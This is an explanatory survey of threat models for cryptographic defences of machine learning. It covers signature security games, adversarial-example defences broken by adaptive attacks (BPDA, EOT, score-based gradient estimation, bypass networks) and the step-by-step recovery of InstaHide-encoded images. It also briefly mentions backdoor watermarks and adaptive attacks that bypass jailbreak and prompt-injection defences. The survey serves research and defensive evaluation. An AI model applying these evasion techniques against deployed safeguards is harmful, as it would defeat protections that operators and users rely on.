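# Threat models for cryptographic defences of AI systems: adversarial examples, robustness certificates and watermarks

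## What does a threat model state, and what does cryptography add to it?

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what counts as success. Every claim that a system is secure depends on one, even if nobody wrote it down. Cryptographers write theirs as mathematics and prove theorems about them. Researchers have applied cryptographic tools (secret keys, signatures, encrypted computation, security proofs) to machine learning to protect models from doctored inputs, keep data private, and put hidden marks in the text, images and models that AI companies release. Many of these defences failed against attackers their designers had not described.

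The signature scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979 shows how much the description matters. A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In Rabin's scheme, the signer publishes a number n, the product of two large primes, and keeps the primes secret. To sign a message M, the signer finds a square root of M modulo n, meaning a number whose square leaves the remainder M when divided by n. Checking the signature takes one multiplication. Finding the root without the primes is as hard as factoring n, so an attacker who only reads other people's signed messages cannot forge a signature unless he can factor n.

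An attacker who can choose the message can recover the secret primes. He picks a random x, squares it modulo n, and asks the signer to sign the result. The signer cannot tell which x he started from and returns some root y. With n = 77 and x = 10, the message is 23 (100 minus 77), which has four square roots modulo 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the signer returns 32, the attacker adds it to his own 10 to get 42. The greatest common divisor of 42 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If the signer returns 45, the same steps give him 11, the other prime. The other two roots don't help him, so he succeeds half the time and can ask again if he fails. The scheme is therefore as strong as factoring only against an attacker who cannot choose messages.

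Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complain in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* that their colleagues called signature schemes "secure" without naming the attack. In their review of earlier schemes, they assess Rabin's scheme separately against two kinds of attacker. Rabin had noticed that his scheme was vulnerable to a chosen-message attack and suggested adding a long random string to each message before signing. That stops the attack, but the proof that forging is as hard as factoring no longer applies to the modified scheme.

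### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model settles six things. Here they are for a signature scheme and for a car's camera that reads road signs.

| Part | Signature scheme | Road-sign camera |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The signer's word on a document | The car's reading of each sign |
| Goal | A signature the signer never made | A stop sign that the car reads as something else |
| Knowledge | The public key and all the algorithms | The model's weights, or only its general type |
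| Access | Signatures on messages of the attacker's choice | Images fed straight to the model, or stickers on a real sign |
| Budget | Computing time, number of signatures requested | Computing time, number of trial images |
| Success condition | The signature passes the check and the message is new | The model errs while a person still sees a stop sign |

It is easy to confuse an attacker's knowledge with their access. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), give the example of a model that detects intruders on a computer network. An insider who holds a copy of the model is strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only the traffic, even though the system is the same. An attacker who sees a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, is usually said to have white-box access, and one who can only send inputs and read outputs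 is said to have black-box access. A cryptographer would say that the black-box attacker has an oracle, which they can query without seeing inside it.

Those two labels are crude. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a later survey of attacks on image classifiers, splits them into separate oracles for the weights, the architecture, the model's scores for every class, its single top answer, the training data, the training code and the defence. Its comparison shows that attacks can succeed with query access alone, so hiding a model's weights may not protect it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one attack that used only the top answer made undefended models err 99.49% of the time, while attacks that used the weights scored between 95.56% and 100%. These figures come from different papers with different limits on how far an image may change, so they do not rank the attacks.

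An attacker's budget can determine whether an attack is practical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack, found by an AI model, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one in which both parties share a key). The attacker may request the encryption of any text, which is a strong power, but needs 2¹⁰⁵ such encryptions, about 4 followed by 31 zeros, and nobody will ever collect that many. The same model also attacked a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. That attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted texts, about a billion, and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer.

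### From a list to a game

A security game turns the list into a procedure between a challenger, who plays the honest user, and an attacker, which can be any program within the budget. It ends by applying a rule that determines who won.

For signatures, Goldwasser and her co-authors sorted the possibilities by severity. Their weakest attacker sees only the public key, and their strongest picks each message after seeing the signatures on all the earlier ones. The worst break is recovery of the secret key, and the mildest is a forged signature on a single message, possibly a meaningless one. The standard definition today pairs the strongest attacker with the mildest break, so a scheme that passes is safe against every other combination on the list. The game runs like this:

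1. The challenger generates a secret key and a matching public key at random, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any message and gets back a signature. The challenger writes the message on a list. They repeat this as often as the budget allows.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature for it.
4. The attacker wins if the signature passes the public check and the message is not on the list.

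The list is there because a signature that the signer made is not a forgery. Rabin's scheme fails at step 2 of this game. The textbook version of RSA, another early scheme, fails without any queries, as lecture slides from TU Graz show. The attacker picks a random signature and applies the public checking formula to it, which produces a message that the signature fits. That message will be gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that such a forgery may be only a minor nuisance, but it still counts as a defeat in the game. This is sensible because the designer cannot know which strings of bits will have a meaning in someone's software.

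Cryptography Engineering's *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* describes an even stricter rule, under which the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message that has already been signed. Most users would not care about the difference, but a shop that detected repeated orders by comparing signatures would ship the goods twice if an attacker resubmitted an order with a new signature.

An attacker's advantage is how much better it does in the game than it would by guessing. Guessing a valid signature almost never works, so in the forgery game the advantage is the chance of winning. Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions* describes another game, in which the attacker receives either truly random bits or the output of a generator and has to tell which. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the advantage is instead the difference between the probability that the attacker answers "random" when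 the bits are random and the probability that it answers "random" when they are not. An attacker that always gives the same answer therefore has an advantage of zero.

Cryptographers call a scheme secure when every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below one over every such polynomial as the parameter grows. These definitions are useful together because a negligible chance of success stays negligible however often an efficient attacker retries. By contrast, an attack that works once in a million attempts succeeds, on average, after a million attempts.

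Throughout the game, the attacker knows every algorithm, and the challenger hides only the secret key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883: a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Designs leak, and replacing one takes years, whereas replacing a key takes a moment. Another reason to rely on a key is that the challenger draws it at random from an enormous known set, so anyone can calculate the odds of guessing it, unlike the odds that an attacker will think of the trick behind a secret defence. A model's weights make a poor key because retraining is expensive and, as Papernot and colleagues point out, companies ship models to smartphones, where an attacker can recover them by reverse engineering.

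### What the proofs rest on

For practical public-key schemes, no one can prove outright that every efficient attacker loses. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) explains that computer scientists lack the tools to show that the underlying problems have no efficient solution. So they start from a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem, such as factoring large numbers. Another hardness assumption, the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, itself has the form of a game. An efficient program is given gˣ, gʸ and a third element of a suitable algebraic group, and the assumption is that it has at most a negligible advantage in telling whether the third element is gˣʸ or is unrelated to x and y.

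A proof by reduction then links the scheme to the assumption by showing how to use any successful attacker to solve the hard problem. For example, if a program could forge Rabin signatures on any message, we could pick a random x, give the program x² to sign, and get back a signature y. Computing the greatest common divisor of x + y and n would then factor n half the time. So if factoring is hard, no such program exists.

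This is the same calculation that broke Rabin's scheme, except that the forging program takes the signer's place. Cryptographers long thought this overlap was unavoidable, because anyone who could query the signer seemed able to use the proof's method to break the scheme. The 1988 scheme avoids this by having the signer first authenticate a fresh random value and then use that value to authenticate the message. Anyone with a general method of forging signatures could still factor one of the signer's public numbers, but the signer's answers don't make this possible.

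Reductions can also be loose. A reduction might convert an attacker that breaks a scheme in a day into a program that solves the hard problem in a billion years, which would be consistent with everything people believe about the problem. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) raises this point against Kyber, which the US standards agency NIST adopted under the name ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys. At the start of Kyber's documentation, its security is based on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), but on page 19 the theorem connecting the two is described as "non-tight".

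The assumption itself can also turn out weaker than people thought. HAWK, a signature scheme built on a different lattice problem, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition when Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to attack it. In about 60 hours the model found a symmetry that nobody had exploited. The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the small version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million; larger keys remain out of reach. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green was struck that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better, because public-key cryptography depends on a few neatly structured problems that too few people have studied.

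At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM. The algorithm beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, but Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found separate weaknesses in existing cryptography, but did not publish the details. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, the newer post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. An AI defence that relies on a hardness assumption also takes on the risk that the assumption will fail. Its designers should name the assumption so that others can tell when it has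 failed.

### What is harder in machine learning

The check at the end of the forgery game is a short program, and everyone who runs it gets the same result. Machine learning mostly has no such program. To define a wrong answer, Fenaux and Kerschbaum have to assume a "ground-truth" function that gives every image its true label, but if anyone could compute that function, there would be no need to train a classifier. Wrong answers are even harder to define for text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a single security game for AI systems in general, gives the example of a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told that it is the one after the current meeting. This answer is correct but useless, and the paper concludes that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose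 system.

"A small change" has no exact definition either. Researchers usually cap how much each pixel's value may change. In common experiments on small colour photographs, the cap is 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people rarely notice. On handwritten digits it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly a third of the way from black to white, which people do notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel exceeds the cap along every sharp edge, though the photograph looks the same to any viewer. The cap is a proxy for human perception, which has no well-established mathematical framework, according to Fenaux and Kerschbaum. "The same quality", which matters when someone rewrites a watermarked text to remove the watermark, is defined even less precisely. Researchers generally settle for a numerical score or a rating from another model.

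Models also make errors when nobody is attacking, so an attack's raw success rate can include errors that the attack didn't cause. If one classifier's error rate on images rises from 5% to 60% under attack, and another's rises from 50% to 70%, the second attack has the higher raw success rate but added far fewer errors. Fenaux and Kerschbaum correct for this by subtracting the square of the ordinary error rate from the square of the error rate under attack, which gives about 0.36 for the first attack and 0.24 for the second. Villa and colleagues count an attacker's advantage only above the system's own error rate.

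Subtraction makes the comparison fair, but the model still makes the errors. If it misreads one ordinary photograph in a hundred, an attacker who needs any misread photograph can expect to find one after about a hundred tries, without any skill. A cryptographer would lengthen the key until the chance of failure was negligible, but machine learning has no equivalent setting. Standard guarantees in machine learning theory also concern the average error over inputs from a fixed source. An attacker will look for inputs that the source practically never produces, and Papernot and colleagues note that a model could in principle fail on such inputs and still be right 100% of the time by the average measure.

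*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that provable defences need a security assumption, such as the hardness of factoring, and that it is unclear what that assumption could be for AI agents, which are models that act through other software.

### What attackers want from AI systems

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker wants an error that people will not catch, such as a virus scanner passing a malicious program as harmless. In one experiment that Papernot and colleagues review, changing an average of 4% of an image's features made a digit classifier give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time.

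A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration to the input within a stated set changes the model's answer. An attacker may search for a harmful alteration just outside that set, or try to obtain a certificate for a wrong answer.

An output watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or sound that a detector can find. A student who hands in generated work wants to remove the watermark so that the text passes as unmarked and still reads well. Someone who wants to blame a company for text its model did not generate needs to forge the watermark, which many papers call spoofing. The formal definitions treat resistance to removal and resistance to forgery as separate properties.

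A model watermark is a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour, meant to show where the model came from. It is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. An attacker may want to remove the mark from a stolen model while keeping the model working, or to use a mark to falsely claim a model that somebody else trained.

### Three omissions to look for

A threat model can leave out an attacker. In the forgery game, only the forger is dishonest, and the signer is assumed to be honest. Goldwasser and her co-authors say they leave out contract signing, where two parties exchange signatures and either could keep the other's without giving their own. Similarly, a watermark designer who considers only removal leaves out the attacker who forges a watermark.

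In other cases the threat model includes an attacker but omits a power that real attackers have. Rabin's proof covered an attacker who only reads signed messages, but a notary signs what clients bring in, so an attacker posing as a client can write the messages. In machine learning the missing power is often knowledge of the defence. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers and found that in none of them did the attacker use any information about a defence. A designer who tests only against attacks like these has not tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

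The hardest omission to spot in a threat model is a real harm that the success condition leaves out, because every theorem may still be true. Papernot and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that cause a face-recognition system to misidentify the wearer. The frames make large changes to a small part of the image, so a proof that no change of up to 8 steps per pixel can alter the system's answer would still hold even as the system admitted the wrong person.

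## Why did so many defences against adversarial examples fail, and does a secret key help?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the formal goal of most research on adversarial examples. For an input x with correct label y and a small distance ε, a model is robust at x if it outputs y for every input x' within distance ε of x, a set called the ε-ball. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with the usual limit of 8 steps in either direction per colour value, the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits.

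Nobody can test every perturbation an attacker could make to an image. A certified defence proves something about all perturbations up to a given size, but most researchers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. That count is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack could lower it. Random testing hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

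The definition doesn't specify an attacker, so it leaves open whether they know the weights or the defence, and how often they may query the model. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum do include a query limit in their definitions, where the oracle that returns a model's scores keeps a count of the queries left.) The definition also has little to do with what many attackers want. A malware writer trying to get past a virus scanner needs the altered program to keep doing its damage, but doesn't care how far it is from the original or whether the scanner wrongly blocks a harmless program. Carlini and colleagues still defend the ε-ball because it is exact enough for other people to refute claims about it. They also think that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though success inside the ball doesn't guarantee success against them.

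### Defences that spoiled the search

To search the ball, an attacker who has the weights defines a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. They then compute its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. They nudge each value in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any value that has passed the cap, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The method is called projected gradient descent, and most later attacks are variations on it.

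A defence can make this attack fail by removing the adversarial examples from the ball, or by leaving them there and spoiling the gradient so that the search misses them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers claimed, without a proof, that all nine would withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on a spoiled gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, always within the limits that the designers had set.

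One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves the string unchanged, so the attacker has no usable gradient. The designers' own attack left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by running each image through the real encoding but computing the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function.

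Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so each gradient reflected only one random draw. The designers had dismissed an attack that averages over many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Nearly every later paper on the subject uses their names for the two techniques, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

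Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, does not hide the gradient, and it remained effective. The best-known version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adding thermometer encoding made it less robust. The designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but it kept only 30% against the new attack, because the model had trained against an attack too weak for it to learn much. The designers' own results already showed that something was wrong with their full-access attack. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different model cut it to 67%, and an attacker who knows less should not do better.

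### Rules for testing, and thirteen more failures

Carlini and colleagues turned warnings of this kind into a checklist. These are the rules that would have caught most of the failures:

- State the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assume that they know how the defence works.
- Write an attack for this particular defence and run it against the whole system, including any preprocessing.
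- Check that many small steps beat one large step, and that gradients beat both random noise and attacks that use only the model's outputs.
- Raise ε until the attack always succeeds. If it never does, the attack is faulty, since an attacker with no limit can replace the image altogether.
- Count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.
- Publish the code and the trained model.

The rules also apply to attackers. An attack that makes larger changes than a defence claims to resist may be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their list.

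By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with techniques already well known in the field. All but one of the design teams replied, and those that replied accepted that the attacks worked. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how the attack needed to change.

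The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for instance, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which signals are kept, so the loss jumps too erratically for its gradient at any one point to be useful to an attacker. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for the plain version and 50% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

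A detector called The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and flags it if the model's scores shift too much. Images from standard attacks stand out on this test because the model either barely misclassifies them or does so with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made adversarial images whose scores imitated those of an ordinary image from another class. The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. The detector then flagged ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

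In a third case, the classifier used so much internal randomness that it misread even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. Anyone could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake, and the ε-ball definition does not limit the number of attempts.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. Similarly, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass language-model defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (inputs that contain an attacker's hidden instructions).

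An adaptive test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, and they usually hope the defence will hold. Cryptography is a natural place to look for help because a security game covers every efficient attacker.

### Classifiers with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, argued that defences failed because the defender usually knew nothing that the attacker didn't. They proposed shuffling the pixels of every image in an order determined by a secret key, and training the classifier on the shuffled images. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they made everything public except the key. Attackers without the key cannot run the whole system themselves, so they cannot compute its gradient. The threat model lets attackers see the classifier's answer to any input, but the experiments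 used only two gradient attacks, neither of which is designed to learn from such answers.

Shuffling a whole photograph destroys most of what a classifier needs, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops to about 65% even with no attacker present. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divided the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffled the 48 colour values inside each block, using the same secret order for every block. Accuracy was then 91.84%, compared with 95.45% for an unprotected model. There are 48! possible orders (about 10^61), too many for an attacker to try them all.

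How well block shuffling works depends almost entirely on what the attacker is allowed to do. The key stays secret in all four results below. The first two come from that paper, the third from *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), and the last from *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022).

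| What the attacker has | What they do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and a random key of their own | Follow the gradient under the wrong key | 3.3% |
| The weights and time to improve a guessed key | Search for a better key, then follow the gradient | 3.7% |
| The model's scores under the right key | Estimate the gradient, or search at random | 98.9% to 99.9% |
| The weights and training images, but no answers under the right key | Train a substitute for the shuffling | 100% |

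The attack in the third row estimates the gradient just by comparing the model's scores. Suppose the model gives "horse" a score of 90%. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the image and the score drops to 89%, then subtracts the same pattern from the original image and the score rises to 91%, so adding the pattern helps the attack. After a few hundred such pairs, the average of the patterns that lower the score points roughly where the gradient would. The shuffling happens inside the system that produces the scores, so the estimate already includes its effect and the attacker never needs to learn the order of the pixels.

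One attack of this kind, SPSA, appears in both 2020 papers with the same settings and against a model of the same accuracy. It succeeded 3% of the time in the earlier paper and 99.7% of the time in the later one. The results differ because, under the earlier threat model, the attacker could not see any "model output with respect to the correct secret key" and could query the model only with a key of their own. But one use proposed in the earlier paper is a self-driving car that holds the key itself, and such a car would apply the correct key to anything put in front of its camera.

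The fourth row shows that preventing attackers from querying the model doesn't protect it either. Rusu and colleagues took the trained weights, froze them, and replaced the secret shuffling with a small new network, which they trained until the whole system classified the training images correctly. They then computed adversarial examples on this substitute, and the examples fooled the real classifier every time. Taran and colleagues had assumed in 2018 that no attacker could train a "bypass" accurate enough to reveal the key, but this attack works without revealing it, because the bypass only has to produce input that the frozen weights can use.

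### What an encryption key has that these keys lack

Designers of keyed classifiers often compare them with ciphers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018), which proposes a keyed detector, argues that the number of possible keys is exponential and that nobody can break an encryption algorithm without the exact key. But a cipher needs more than a large number of keys to be secure. In the usual security game for encryption, the attacker may request the encryption of any messages they like. They then submit two messages of equal length, receive the encryption of one, and have to say which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do more than negligibly better than random guessing. The game allows queries from the start, and the attacker wins by learning about a message's contents, which is the harm that users care about.

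In a matching game for a keyed classifier, the challenger draws a key and trains the model, and the attacker sends images and receives scores. The attacker wins by producing an image inside the perturbation ball that the model misclassifies. Against block shuffling, the attacker wins almost every time. Its designers had argued that the attacker cannot find the key, which may well be true but is a different claim.

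An attacker can also find a useful key for a keyed classifier by gradually improving a guess, because a nearly correct key gives nearly correct answers. This doesn't work with AES, where decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in a single bit produces noise that gives no hint of how close the guess was. AprilPyone and Kiya tested a variant of the classifier that inverts half of the colour values in each block instead of shuffling them. An attacker with the model's weights started from a random key, swapped two entries at a time and kept every swap that raised the model's accuracy. Attacks with the resulting key succeeded 78% of the time, although the variant has some 32 trillion possible keys.

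Taran and colleagues ask for a key with at least as much randomness as the image. This condition recalls the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable as long as no key is used twice. But a classifier has to use the same key on every image, because its weights fit only the transformation defined by that key.

After their own retest, AprilPyone and Kiya proposed a repair that uses nine models, each with a different key. The user sees one model's scores and an answer decided by a majority vote of all nine. The success rate of the three query attacks fell to between 0.8% and 8.9%. But all three attacks rely on the scores, which come from only one of the nine models. An attacker who knew the design would ignore the scores and work from the final answers. This is slower but, according to Tramèr and colleagues, can do as well as a gradient attack if it runs for long enough. AprilPyone and Kiya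 didn't test such an attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) gave another reason to doubt the repair, because it had found that combinations of weak defences were not much harder to break than their parts.

### Is a secret key a fair assumption?

Defenders have a reasonable case for relying on a secret key, since all of practical cryptography assumes that somebody can keep one, and a classifier may run on a guarded server or inside a tamper-resistant chip. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker learns nothing about it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed list of numbers that the defender adds to the model's output, since anyone who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract it and recover the list.

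The key in a keyed classifier is hard to replace, because a new key means training the model again. Keeping the key secret is also not enough. The query attacks succeed without recovering it, so a key could stay secret and still give no protection. The defence needs queries to reveal nothing useful for building an adversarial example. A classifier that reports detailed scores can hardly meet this condition unless using those scores is a hard computational problem. Theorists have argued that this is possible for some tasks, but nobody has built such a classifier for photographs.

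Defenders have a better argument when the attacker cannot access the particular model they want to fool. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) recommends a separate key for every device. An attacker might buy one car, take it apart and learn to fool it with a doctored road sign, but the same sign should then fail on every other car. This claim is about a specific attacker and can be tested.

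Rusu and colleagues ran the most careful test, on their own keyed defence, LINAC. For each image, LINAC trains a tiny network to reproduce it, starting from random values set by a secret 64-bit key, and passes that network's internal activations to the classifier. In their threat model, the attacker has everything except the key, and they state that the attacker therefore cannot obtain the model's outputs on new images. With no attack, the classifier is right 93% of the time.

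Some of the results favour the defenders. The best of 100,000 random keys gave 57% accuracy. Images from a gradient-free attack on ten models trained with other keys still left the original model more than 75% accurate, so different keys seem to produce models with different weak points. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained model that has no key cut LINAC's accuracy to 39%. An attacker can make these without LINAC's key, its weights or any queries to it. The bypass attack, which uses the weights, cut accuracy to 35%. The adversarially trained model in the 2018 study kept 47% accuracy with nothing kept secret. The last two figures come from different networks and attacks, so the gap between them means little, but they are no evidence that the secret key gave protection that adversarial training could not.

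Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders the attacks they tried, not that it is robust. Other papers have been less careful. More than a year after the designers' own retest, *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) repeats that an attacker "will not obtain any useful information on the model" while the key stays secret. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) repeats this too, but it also concedes that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence, and it proposes several secret transformations instead of one.

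A fair version of the assumption is therefore that the attacker has neither the key nor any answers computed with it. This doesn't hold for most services open to the public, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should always allow queries. The assumption may still suit a fleet of devices with separate keys, if the designers measure how well attacks carry over to one device from another and from unkeyed models.

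### Keyed and randomised defences in 2025 and 2026

Some defences draw fresh randomness for every query instead of fixing a key. This leaves an attacker no lasting secret to steal, but the attacker can average out the randomness. (Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but uses the averaged answer to prove a guarantee.) A fixed key can't be averaged out, but it lets the attacker experiment against a defence that doesn't change.

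*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by deterministically distorting the scores that the model reveals, so that an attacker who estimates the gradient from them moves in the wrong direction. Averaging many answers removes noise but leaves a deterministic bias in place. The defence held up against EOT and a newer attack that tries to estimate and exploit patterns in a defence. The paper acknowledges that these results don't establish that the bias is why the defence worked. An attacker could also try to learn the bias and correct for it, as with the fixed list of numbers that Carlini and colleagues warned about.

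*DRIFT* (2025), which passes images through several transformations that respond differently to an attack, reports strong results against BPDA and EOT. Both attacks were at least seven years old by then, and the tests used 40 steps and half the usual cap. Tramèr and colleagues had already criticised the habit of borrowing attacks from earlier defences. Early in their tests of k-Winners-Take-All, they raised the number of steps from 40 to 400.

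*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that relies on a fixed secret string of bits. The attacker knows everything else and averages over several strings the defender might have drawn. This sensibly models an attacker who has to guess, but block shuffling also withstood guessing. The detector should therefore be tested against an attacker who sends images to the deployed version and learns from which ones it flags.

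*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a secret key against a related threat, attackers who tamper with a model's weights instead of its inputs. The defence uses the key to reorder and rescale the channels inside a network, which is meant to hide which weights are worth changing. A 64-channel layer has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper claims no cryptographic secrecy. It says that statistics stored in the model may reveal roughly which channels belong together, and that the key only makes the sensitive ones harder to find.

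## What goes wrong when cryptography protects the data or the computation around a model?

Hospitals could train better models if they pooled their scans, but privacy law often forbids it. Cryptographers have two well-studied solutions: fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input private. Both come with security proofs, but both are slow. *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022) reports that running a model under homomorphic encryption takes 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as running it normally. Training takes far more computing than running. From 2020, several teams tried a faster approach, in which the data owner disguises each image and publishes the disguised copy so that anyone can train on it with ordinary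 software.

### InstaHide: encryption without a security game

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) disguises an image in two steps. In the strongest version, the first step averages the private image with another private image and four from a large public collection such as ImageNet, using random weights. The second step randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which have already been rescaled to run from -1 to 1. Every encoding uses new images and new flips, which the designers call a one-time key. The method adds less than 5% to training time. On CIFAR-10, a model trained this way is about 90% accurate, compared with 95% for an unprotected model and 72% for one trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide the influence of any single image.

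InstaHide's random sign flips resemble a one-time pad, but the pad works on bits. Adding a random bit to a secret bit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the secret was. Flipping the sign of 0.8 gives 0.8 or -0.8, so the attacker still learns the 0.8. Carlini (2020) points out in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* that random flips reveal exactly as much as publishing the absolute value of every pixel, and a cat in a photograph is still clearly recognisable from those values.

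The designers mainly argued that finding the public images in the mixture would take too much computation. With some 10⁷ candidates and four to find, trying every combination would take about 10²⁸ attempts. They also linked the search to a problem that computer scientists believe is hard, but only for worst-case inputs, where an "image" may be any list of numbers. That link shows that some collections would be hard to recover, but not that photographs would be. A cryptographic hardness assumption, by contrast, has to cover the keys and messages that the scheme actually produces.

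The paper has no security game, so it has no rule for deciding when an attacker has won. Carlini's complaint is that nobody could refute the privacy claim until the designers released a public challenge four months later. The data in Huang, Song and colleagues' *InstaHide Challenge* (2020) are 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with the strongest version. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered the images as follows:

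1. Drop the sign of every pixel, which makes the flips irrelevant.
2. Train a neural network, on encodings made for the purpose, to tell whether two encodings contain the same private image. It was right 91% of the time.
3. Compare all the challenge encodings with one another and sort them into 100 groups, one for each private image. A second network, which compares an encoding with four members of a group at once, raised the accuracy to 96%.
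4. Read the mixing weights from the published labels, which InstaHide mixes in the same proportions as the images.
5. Search for the 100 images that best explain all 5,000 encodings, treating the public images as noise.

The attack does not search for the public images, so the figure of 10²⁸ does not apply to it. It produced close copies of all 100 private images. On the challenge's scoreboard, where 1 means identical, the better of its two versions has an average similarity of 0.90 to the nearer of the two private images in each encoding. The computation took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which Carlini says anyone could rent for under $20. A separate attack scored 0.98 by exploiting the challenge software's ordinary random number generator, whose later outputs an attacker can predict from earlier ones. The designers fairly describe that as an implementation bug.

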